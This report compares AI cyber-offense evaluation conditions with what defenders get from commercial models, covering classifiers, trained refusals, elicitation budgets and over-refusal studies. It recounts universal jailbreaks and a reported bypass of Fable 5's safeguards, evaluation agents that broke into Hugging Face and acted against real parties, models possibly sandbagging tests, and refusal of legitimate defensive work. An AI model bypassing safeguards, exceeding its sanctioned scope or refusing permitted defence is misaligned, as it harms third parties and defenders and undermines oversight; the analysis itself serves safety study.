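# AI offense tests and the models defenders use: differences in safeguards, tooling and budget

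## What offense tests measure and what defenders run

A dangerous-capability test measures how well an AI system can do tasks that would help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. AI companies and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests on new models before release. The result is an offense score, for example the share of attack tasks the model completed. Companies use it to decide how much protection a model needs before the public gets it.

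Testers and defenders rarely run a model in the same way. Testers usually switch off some of the safeguards, build software around the model for the test and pay for long runs, while most defenders use the commercial product with its safeguards on and whatever tools and money they have. This complicates what people tend to conclude when a new model does well on attack tasks, which is that defenders have gained a better tool too. They conclude this because attackers and defenders of computer systems share many skills, and a tool that finds software flaws quickly is useful to both.

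In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) tie dangerous-capability tests to a capability threshold, the level at which access to a model would significantly improve someone's ability to cause severe harm compared with existing tools. Testers cannot measure this directly, because doing so could mean letting an amateur try to build a bioweapon with AI help. They use proxy tasks instead: multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions that a person grades, trials in which people attempt a difficult task with the model's help, and agent tasks, which the model does itself. Cyber testers rely heavily on agent tasks.

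### One test from start to finish

AISI built "The Last Ones", an agent task that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The attack starts with reconnaissance and ends with control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results for that model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

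The exercise assumes that the attacker already has a foothold, so AISI gave the model access to the network and directed it to attack. A language model by itself only produces text. Testers therefore wrap it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a virtual machine and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. This continues until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out. The budget is the testers' limit on tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), turns, attempts, time or money. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

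Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of the 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The offense score could be reported as 30% of attempts or 69% of steps, which give rather different impressions. With only 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of full takeovers runs from about 7% to 65%.

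Later results varied considerably. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports 6 successes in 10 for a later snapshot of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its next family of models, lists AISI's results as 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 7 in 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models.

AISI warns that the simulated network behind these numbers has no active defenders and little of the defensive software that real companies run, and that the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. These warnings cover what an attacker could do to a real target, but not what a security team would get from the same model.

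### Refusals, blocks and the three versions of a model

Two kinds of safeguard can stop a model from answering a request. The model can be trained to decline certain requests, which is called a refusal. A separate AI system, called a classifier, can also screen requests and replies and stop them, which is called a block. OpenAI says that in GPT-5.6, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity or biology. If it does, a slower model reads the exchange, sorts it by type of risk and blocks what the policy doesn't allow. The two larger models, Sol and Terra, also have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause an answer midway.

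Testers can remove only the classifiers that screen a model's use, or its refusals as well. A helpful-only model is one the developer trained to follow instructions but never trained to refuse harmful ones. Production weights with classifiers off are the model customers use, including its trained refusals, but without the screening. Ordinary customers get only the full production model, which has both the refusals and the classifiers. "Safeguards off" could describe either a helpful-only model or production weights without classifiers, so the phrase is ambiguous unless the tester also says whether the model was trained to refuse.

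Published scores do not always make clear which safeguards the tested model had. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version OpenAI calls "railfree", which presumably means close to helpful-only, all with the biological content filters disabled. OpenAI reports the best scores from SecureBio's strongest configurations, including 53.5% on a virology test, but readers cannot tell from that figure whether it came from a model with or without its refusals.

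Safeguards can greatly change a model's offense score. OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around the safeguards on many different requests without being adapted to each one, and tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, about the same as the 83.6% it solved without it. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The underlying model and the tasks were the same throughout. These results don't measure how safeguards affect defenders, who send different requests and have no reason to disguise them. But they do show that an offense score depends on the safeguards as well as the model, so a score quoted for the model alone is incomplete.

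### Why testers try so hard

Elicitation is everything a tester does to draw out a model's ability: prompts, tools, extra training, repeated attempts and computing power. Shah and colleagues describe the target as the score a motivated bad actor could plausibly reach with a comparable amount of elicitation.

Developers typically want to use an offense test to argue that a model needs no special protection because it lacks the ability to do serious harm. A low score supports that argument only if the testers tried about as hard as an attacker would. If they try too hard, the developer adds safeguards it did not need, and if they don't try hard enough, a dangerous model is released without them. Shah and colleagues therefore conclude that, to put an upper bound on risk, testers should use models with no safeguards suppressing their abilities.

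They give three reasons for this. Someone who steals a model or downloads openly released weights can remove its safeguards with a little more training. New techniques can also improve a model's performance long after release. In one case they cite, researchers improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, largely by giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. Hard elicitation also helps check that nobody has adjusted the model to fail the test while keeping the ability.

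A biology test in OpenAI's card shows how suppressed ability can distort a result. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI uses the experts' consensus score of 80% as its threshold. GPT-5.4 Thinking, an earlier model, scored 65% when OpenAI marked its answers as they stood, and 83.8% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. That adjustment is generous, since the model would surely have got some of those questions wrong. But the raw score is below the threshold and the adjusted score is above it, so a developer deciding on safeguards would take a greater risk by relying on the raw score.

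Shah and colleagues leave open the question of how much elicitation is enough. They point out that a tester can always find some further way to improve a model's performance, so there is no natural place to stop. They say a cautious developer could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort.

In practice, a test score is a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI uses the phrase "a lower bound" for its own results and says that longer runs or different scaffolds might bring out more. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. Testers hope that the score is also an upper bound on what attackers will manage, and both can be true. For defenders it is neither, because a team with safeguards in its way may get much less out of the model than the score suggests, and one with a better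 scaffold than the tester's may get more.

### Test conditions beside a defender's

Two documents from 2026 describe their test conditions in enough detail for a comparison. One is AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which AISI published after agents in a July test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI explains the test set-up because it contributed to the incident. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had deliberately turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. Both conditions were standard in its cyber testing, and AISI says the public does not get models in this configuration. It also describes the models as alignment-trained, which suggests that they were production weights with classifiers off rather than helpful-only models. The April evaluation of Mythos Preview does not mention classifiers, but if AISI followed its standard practice, they were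 off there too.

The other document is OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, which describes the tools, attempts and time limits for each test. The last column of the table describes a security team using a default account, with no special arrangement with the provider. Its entries on safeguards are based on OpenAI's card. The entries on tools, budget, attempts and targets are assumptions about a team that hasn't built its own scaffold, and some teams are better equipped.

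| Condition | AISI's cyber ranges | OpenAI's own cyber tests of GPT-5.6 | Defender on a default account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Off | Not given in the cyber section | On |
| Trained refusals | Apparently present | Not given in the cyber section | Present |
| Tools and scaffold | Agent on a virtual machine, with internet access to fetch tools | Linux machine with offensive tools preinstalled; for the most open-ended test, a harness that sustains many parallel lines of work | The provider's chat or coding product, and the team's existing tools |
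| Budget | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Two and six hours on one exploit test; campaigns of several days on the most open-ended | What the subscription or usage bill allows |
| Attempts | 10 on The Last Ones | 3 or 5 per task on some tests | What staff time allows |
| Target | Simulated network without active defenders | Mostly isolated copies of vulnerable software; some current, hardened software | Systems that the team has to keep running |

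The OpenAI column has gaps, although the card is otherwise thorough. Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag test, a set of 63 puzzles in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI describes the machine, tools and scoring for this test, but does not say there whether classifiers were running or whether the model had its usual refusals. We can only guess from the high score that Sol met few obstacles.

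VulnLMP, OpenAI's most open-ended cyber test, measures Sol at a kind of work that OpenAI tries to withhold from ordinary customers. In the test, Sol spent days searching widely deployed software for flaws, pursuing many lines of investigation in parallel, and found credible memory-safety problems in well-protected programs. OpenAI's classifiers restrict "scaled agentic vulnerability research and chained exploit development" for users outside its trusted-access programme, which relaxes safeguards for users whose identity and purpose have been checked. The default policy does allow people to use the model to look for vulnerabilities in code, debug, and automate routine security operations, which are useful to defenders but were not measured by VulnLMP.

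Safeguards can interfere even with permitted work. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter blocking for Sol may cause friction for harmless users, and offers them an easy way to retry a prompt on a less capable model. Sol's offense score doesn't measure the model a defender uses for that retry.

### The inference and what it assumes

People rarely state outright the inference that a model will help defenders as much as it succeeds at attack tasks. They usually make it by moving from test results to a general remark about defence. After presenting the Mythos Preview results, AISI adds that AI cyber capabilities are dual-use and can bring "game-changing improvements in defence". *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study on frontier models in cyber defence, likewise cites AISI's evaluations as background to its own trials. Neither is wrong to do so, as attack results are some evidence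 of what a model could do for a defender, though how much is an open question. OpenAI is more careful in its safety overview of the newer GPT-6 Astra, where it says that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". Others tend to leave out that condition when they repeat the claim.

For the inference to hold, the tasks must carry over and so must the conditions.

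The tasks in offense tests may not match the work defenders do. Defenders have to sort real flaws from false alarms, write patches that do not break anything and find weak settings in their own systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used frontier models to look for such settings in its own cloud platform. A simulated network takeover tests little of this work directly. A low score on full attacks could understate a model's value to defenders, who can often fix a flaw without building an exploit. OpenAI judges GPT-5.6 to be better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and on VulnLMP the main obstacles were deciding which flaws to pursue and turning crashes into working exploits.

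The conditions are a separate matter. A defender could face exactly the task that the tester set and still fail, because a classifier stopped the session halfway or the money ran out. A little notation keeps the two apart. Let P(tasks, conditions) be a model's success rate on some set of tasks under some set of conditions. The offense score is then P(attack, test), and what the defender gets is P(defence, defender). The difference between them splits into two parts:

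P(attack, test) − P(defence, defender) = [P(attack, test) − P(defence, test)] + [P(defence, test) − P(defence, defender)]

The left-hand bracket is the error from assuming that the tasks carry over, and the right-hand bracket is the error from assuming that the conditions do. Either error can be negative, which makes the offense score understate what defenders have. The two errors can also cancel out, so a score that matches a defender's experience does not prove that either assumption was sound.

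The rest of this section covers the right-hand bracket, the conditions. It contains only defence tasks, whereas most published comparisons of safeguards on and off use attack tasks. Classifiers react to what the user asks for, so results from attack tasks may not carry over to defence. The fall from 83% to zero on CyberGym came from an attacker's jailbreak against safeguards that OpenAI had tuned to stop it. It would be a very poor estimate of what a team loses when it asks the same model to help patch its own code.

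## Classifiers that block defensive requests

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has classifiers that screen for cybersecurity, biology and other subjects. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights but with some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations, beginning with defenders of critical software. Both versions have the same trained refusals, so a difference in their scores should come from the classifiers and what happens after a block. Comparing them is therefore an unusually useful way to measure how much the classifiers hinder users of the public version.

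### From request to answer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes two-stage screening, much like OpenAI's for GPT-5.6. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic. When it flags a conversation, a second classifier, which is a trained language model, examines the conversation, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. The screening also covers replies, so a harmless question can lead to a block if the answer includes restricted material.

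The handling of a flagged request depends on whether the user reaches the model through an app or the API. In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, the request goes automatically to a weaker model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and the user gets a notice (Anthropic, 2026). The API, which companies use to connect their own software to the model, blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Developers can write code that retries or switches to another model, or they can turn on automatic fallback on Anthropic's side. If a security team builds an agent on the API and overlooks this setting, a flagged request will stop the agent's run, even though the same question typed into the app would get an answer from Opus.

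### Four categories and a safety margin

In a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts security work into four categories and gives examples of each. The table lists some of them.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, evading antivirus software, copying stolen data to an outside machine | Block all of it |
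| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system with the owner's permission), bug bounties, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
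| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, patching, log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Defenders do some of the work in every row. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use defence evasion and data exfiltration, both of which it prohibits, and that high-risk dual use is part of a security professional's daily work. It says that the difference between a legitimate penetration test and a crime is who is doing it and with what authorization. A classifier usually cannot check either from the text of a request. So for a team that tests its own company's defences by attacking them, most of the blocks on Fable 5 are what the policy intends, and a more accurate classifier would not remove them.

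Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models could also find, but to block the discovery of very complex flaws that usually only top experts catch. Defenders need the first kind of help, and attackers gain little from it. The line is hard to apply because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it. Fable 5's offense score stands out because the model finds and exploits flaws that other models miss, and Anthropic tries to keep that ability from ordinary users. If the classifiers work perfectly, a defender on a default account gets roughly the same bug-finding ability that other models already offered.

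Blocks on low-risk work come instead from where the provider sets the blocking threshold. A classifier in effect rates how harmful each request looks, and a lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless work. Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low enough to block requests it believes are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because slightly fooling the classifiers gives access only to tasks in the margin, and reaching anything dangerous would take a much better jailbreak.

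Attackers are a small minority of users, so most of the people this policy stops will be innocent. If 1 in 1,000 security requests is harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about ten harmless requests for every harmful one. These numbers are invented, but even a very good classifier will flag mostly harmless requests if attackers are rare enough.

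Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model, and it tightened the safeguards again within weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government put export controls on both versions on June 12, after it learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards by prompting the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended both versions for everyone. It found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and concluded that the bypass had only given access to routine defensive work.

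Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway and brought Fable back on July 1. The new classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic has an interest in making the bypass look minor, but if its account is right, defenders lost some access to help that attackers could already get from other models.

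Classifier margins can also shrink. Anthropic later retuned Fable's biology classifier to trigger on many fewer harmless requests. On the help page for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic still acknowledges false positives and says it is working to reduce them. Any estimate of how much these classifiers hinder defenders should therefore state when it was made.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, many of whom never ask about security, so the rate for security work could be much higher. If 3% of sessions were security work and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the total could still be under 5%. The figure also predates the stricter July classifier.

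The other figure comes from a test of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, in which Fable declined 0.01% of requests through the API. Anthropic ran this test with fallback to a weaker model, Opus, enabled, so a request that Fable's classifiers blocked and Opus answered would presumably not count as declined. The test also used single questions across 16 policy areas, which differ greatly from a security agent's usual work.

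### Why a block costs an agent more

Someone whose request is blocked in a chat can reword it and lose about a minute. An agent sends a new request after every command, so a long task can involve hundreds of requests. A single block ends the run if the software around the agent doesn't handle blocks.

Let b be the probability that the classifiers wrongly block a harmless request, and n the number of requests in a run. If every request has the same chance of a block, and one block does not make another more or less likely, the share of runs that survive all n requests is

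(1 − b)^n

With a wrong-block rate b of 1% and n at 100 requests, the chance that a run finishes without a block is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 300 requests it falls to about 5%. For 90% of 100-request runs to finish, b would have to be about 0.1%. A chat user would hardly notice one wrong block in a hundred questions, but the same rate would make many agents useless.

A value of b near 1% is plausible for some kinds of work. Fable's classifiers interrupted 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that a model carries out at the command line. Assuming a typical trial took between 20 and 100 requests, b would be about 1.2% at 20 requests and 0.2% at 100. Security work probably triggers the classifiers more often than these coding tasks do.

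The formula's weak point is its assumption that blocks are independent, because some tasks are full of material that triggers the classifiers and others contain none. Suppose that b still averages 1%, but that a tenth of the tasks have a rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of zero. About 90% of 100-request runs would then finish without a block, compared with 37% if every task had a 1% rate. Almost all the runs in the high-rate tenth would fail, and they would tend to belong to the same teams, probably those that handle malware and live attacks. An average over all users would make the classifiers look tolerable even though these teams could barely use the model.

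The chance of a block can also rise during a run, because the classifiers check more than the latest message. 10a Labs, a security firm that tested the safeguards, found that they detected the broader pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together. On ExploitBench, where a model must build exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of Fable's 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. Those flags were correct because the task was offensive, but a defender investigating an intrusion also fills the conversation with attack material as the work goes on. A team could therefore try Fable on a short example, see no blocks and then have the full-length run blocked.

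A classifier that has flagged a piece of text will usually flag it again, so after a block the agent has to reword the request or drop part of the conversation. Retrying would help more if the second verdict were independent of the first. One retry after each block would then cut the effective block rate from 1% to 0.01%, and 99% of 100-request runs would finish without being stopped.

Anthropic built an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns and could rewind or restart whenever it hit a block. It completed 5% of a set of short offensive tasks on Fable, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with that model's default safeguards. A defender whose request falls in the safety margin would probably get through more often, because the request is further from what the classifiers are meant to catch. Still, an agent that keeps rewording blocked requests is behaving much like an attacker, and providers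 watch for that. Blocking is also hard to predict near the margin, where ALICE, another outside tester, found it inconsistent for dual-use requests.

When a blocked request falls back to a weaker model, the run continues and the team keeps its work, but the answers are worse. How much worse depends on how much weaker that model is at the task.

### The same model with and without its classifiers

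Anthropic published scores for both versions on several tests of ordinary computer work. Fable's scores include the effect of falling back to Opus 4.8, and the last column shows the scores for Opus 4.8 alone.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (larger and harder fixes) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
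| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding tasks at the command line) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding a program from its compiled form) | 84–93% | Not reported, because the classifiers block the task | 79–88% |

The classifiers barely lowered scores on the first three tests. In June, a defender who mainly writes and repairs code got practically the full model, and for that work Mythos's score is a fair guide to how the public product performs. The July classifier may have changed this somewhat, because its extra false positives affect coding and debugging.

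Fallback starts to matter on Terminal-Bench, where Mythos led Opus by 5.3 points and Fable by 3.7. The classifiers therefore removed about 70% of Mythos's lead over Opus by interrupting a fifth of the trials. That loss is larger than a simple mixture of the two models would produce. If the uninterrupted trials had succeeded at Mythos's average rate and the interrupted ones at Opus's, Fable would have scored 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7, or about 86.9%, instead of 84.3%.

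The interrupted tasks may have been harder than average, or Opus may have struggled to continue another model's half-finished work. The difference between Mythos and Fable could also be chance. Its standard error is about 2.3 points if Anthropic ran the same 445 trials for each version and the trials were independent.

Suppose a team runs these tasks through the API on the default setting, without fallback, and every block ends the trial in failure. Fable would lose 20.9% of its trials to blocks, so it could score at most 79.1%. Opus scored 82.7% on its own. The team would do better to use Opus from the start, even though Fable would rank higher on ability.

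For cybersecurity tests Anthropic gives no separate Fable scores. It reports that the classifiers fired consistently on all of them, so Fable fell back and performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. In a mode that blocks flagged requests without passing them to Opus, Anthropic found that Fable made no progress at all. A safeguards-off score for Mythos therefore overstates what Fable offers by at least the gap between Mythos and Opus, and this gap varies enormously:

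| Cyber test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz: finding any crash that corrupts memory | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| ExploitBench: share of exploitation steps completed | 78% | 40% |
| Firefox 147: producing a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The loss is smallest on CyberGym, which is probably the closest of the four to confirming a reported flaw before fixing it. It is largest for complete exploits, which many defenders never need to write. As a measure of Fable's value to defenders, the Firefox result would be badly wrong, while the CyberGym result would be off by about 6 points.

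Even that may be optimistic for a default account. Anthropic switched off all safeguards for the ExploitBench comparison and presumably did the same for Opus on the other cyber tests. The Opus that customers use has its own blocking cyber safeguards, and Anthropic advises people with dual-use work to use it through its Cyber Verification Program, a form of trusted access. A request from a default account that falls back from Fable to Opus can therefore be blocked again.

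### The Hugging Face incident from both sides

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attacking models were running in an offense test with reduced safeguards, while the investigators first tried commercial models with safeguards on.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own models, which had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark for exploiting software flaws, in an internal evaluation. OpenAI had left out its production classifiers to measure the models' maximum ability, and it describes the models as having "reduced cyber refusals". Both safeguards were therefore weaker than in its products, although it is unclear from "reduced" how many refusals remained.

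OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that the models also lacked the system prompts and automatic review it uses in deployment. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI concludes that its production guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. The attack was real, but the models ran in a test configuration that customers could not buy.

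Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the defenders' account of the compromise. AI worked well for detection. The company's detection system, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, flagged the compromise. The responders then had to use a log of more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

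Hugging Face's incident responders first sent large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code to frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' guardrails blocked these requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours, which they say would usually take days, and none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

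Hugging Face did not name the commercial models at first. A later report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

Anthropic's categories count log analysis and incident response as benign, so by that standard the blocks on the Hugging Face analysis were false positives. The most likely explanation is that the categories describe a person's purpose, while the classifiers work from text and the model's internal activity. An incident log consists largely of what the attacker typed, so someone who pastes it into a request for analysis is submitting commands from the prohibited and high-risk rows of Anthropic's table, even though the task itself is benign.

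In June, Anthropic left Fable out of ProgramBench because its classifiers block attempts to reconstruct how a compiled program behaves. Reverse engineering malware requires similar skills, and Anthropic counts it as benign.

Blocks also affect log analysis, but differently from the agent runs above, because the investigators can carry on after one. If they had sent the log in batches of 100 events, or about 170 requests, and the classifiers had blocked 10% of them, the analysis would have been missing about 1,700 events. The classifiers would be most likely to block the batches with the clearest attack activity, which investigators need most. A team can't responsibly use a record with those gaps to say which credentials are safe.

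The case is strong evidence that blocks can obstruct legitimate defence in an emergency, but it gives little indication of how often this happens. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no count of blocked requests, and the company's descriptions do not distinguish classifier blocks from refusals by the models themselves. Anthropic had introduced its stricter classifier for Fable about two weeks before the analysis, but it is unclear whether that made a difference. The attacking and defending models also came from different companies, so the incident cannot show how much safeguards limited what any one model could do.

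The blocks harmed Hugging Face less than they might have, because it had the hardware and staff to run a large model itself. Many companies would have had to choose between an incomplete analysis and doing the work by hand. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and it advises defenders to have a capable model of their own vetted and ready before an incident. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, but Hugging Face's responders had already begun their reconstruction with open models by the time the two companies' teams connected.

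## Refusals trained into the model

For a security team like Hugging Face's, it matters whether a classifier stopped a request or the model declined it, because the remedies differ. A classifier runs outside the model, so a provider can switch it off for a single customer. A refusal comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which are the same for every customer using that version of the model and do not change when the classifier is switched off.

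*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually train a model to refuse. The developer writes a detailed policy, collects example requests and responses that follow it (some written by people, some by other models), and trains the model on them. The trained model tends to decline requests like those in the examples, but its response can depend on wording and context as well as the task. To loosen these refusals, the developer must either train another version of the model or have already trained the existing one to treat some users differently.

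Refusals are also harder for software to detect than blocks. Anthropic's API returns a reason with a block, which a program can check for, but a refusal arrives as ordinary text, so an agent's scaffold may record it as the result of that step and continue.

### Requests from a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measures how often refusals affect defenders, using 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Each record is one request and one reply. The replies came from three 2024 models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June version), OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

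Researchers at the AI data company Scale AI counted 291 refusals, including flat refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and answers too general to act on.

| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary / without | 30.5% / 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorization / without | 21.8% / 11.6% |
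| Attack vocabulary with a statement of authorization / without one | 50.0% / 28.7% |
| System hardening (tightening settings so that attackers have fewer ways in) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The log analysis requests, none of which were refused, were probably very different from Hugging Face's. A student who asks how to search a log sends the model few attack commands, while Hugging Face's responders sent large volumes of them.

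"Attack vocabulary" means any of 11 words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". These words have a large effect on refusals, but few requests contained them. The published percentages imply that about 120 of the 2,390 requests did, and that the models refused about 35 of them. Nearly nine in ten refusals therefore came from requests with none of the 11 words.

The cause of the refusals is less certain. Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a program that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning scored 0.83. One that used only whether the request contained attack words or a statement of authorization scored 0.57. They conclude that the models were reacting to how close a request's meaning was to harmful content, not just to its words. The comparison slightly disadvantages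 the second program, which had little to predict from because 95% of requests lacked the words. Campbell's blog post about the results, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026), instead calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data, but the paper's explanation fits the counts better.

Students who said that they were on the defending team, or that the exercise was authorized, received more refusals than students who did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, and that models may have learned to associate such claims with misuse because attackers often make them to get around safeguards.

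Another explanation may be that people tend to mention permission when they are asking for something sensitive. To test this, the researchers rewrote requests to remove the statement of authorization, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the raw comparison, but it isn't conclusive. They describe rewriting requests that the models had refused, and a model's answer can change from one attempt to the next, so some of these requests might have succeeded on a second try without any rewriting. The paper doesn't report resubmitting the original requests unchanged as a control. The 50% rate for attack words combined with authorization is even weaker evidence, since the percentages imply that it is based on about ten requests.

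The dataset's "defensive" requests include one from a student who wanted a tool to train a competition team. The tool would try default passwords on every web application on the network every five seconds. Llama refused the request, then answered a reworded version. The purpose was legitimate, but this was an attack tool, so a model given only the text had some reason for caution.

### How far the competition results reach

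The researchers identified refusals by searching the replies for set phrases, such as "I'm unable to" and "could be misused for". A reply that gives a warning and then a complete answer can therefore count as a refusal. To check the method, three of the authors read 200 replies. The search had marked 100 of them as refusals, and the readers marked 70. The two disagreed on 40 replies, so the search had wrongly marked 35 as refusals and missed 5.

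Campbell and colleagues infer that their rates are upper bounds. But the search also missed some refusals, which matter because it left far more replies unmarked than marked. If the same error rates held across the whole dataset, the two kinds of error would roughly cancel and the true refusal rate would still be about 12%. The comparisons between groups are less reliable, because a helpful answer about an exploit is more likely to include a warning about misuse than a helpful answer about a firewall. The search therefore probably exaggerates the effect of attack vocabulary on refusals.

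The rates for individual tasks need similar care because the paper does not give the number of requests per task. A rate of 43.8% could mean 7 refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160.

The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Developers have retrained their models many times since 2024, so there is no reason to expect a current model to refuse 12.2% of the same requests. However, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were still facing high refusal rates across frontier models, although it gave no figures and may have counted classifier blocks as refusals. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra unnecessarily refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this claim is about harmless requests in general, not security work specifically.

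The study also tested no agents. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals would do more harm in agents, because an agent can report a task as complete while the system remains exposed. They add that developers often tell a security agent in its instructions that it is authorized, which might raise its refusal rate. Both concerns are reasonable, but their claim that agents cannot rephrase or retry is too strong, since a developer can build a scaffold that recognizes refusals and tries again. Single requests to 2024 chatbots can show that the chatbots refused legitimate users, but not how often an agent would fail in 2026.

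### Refusals that remain without the guardrails

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) contains newer figures. Daybreak is the company's trusted-access programme for defenders, and since August it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level guardrails, the screening that OpenAI runs around the model. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it built from Sol and trained to refuse less.

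OpenAI compared them on an internal test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. It measures how often a model responds to requests for advanced work such as bypassing authentication, gaining higher privileges on a system, or chaining exploits.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
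| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

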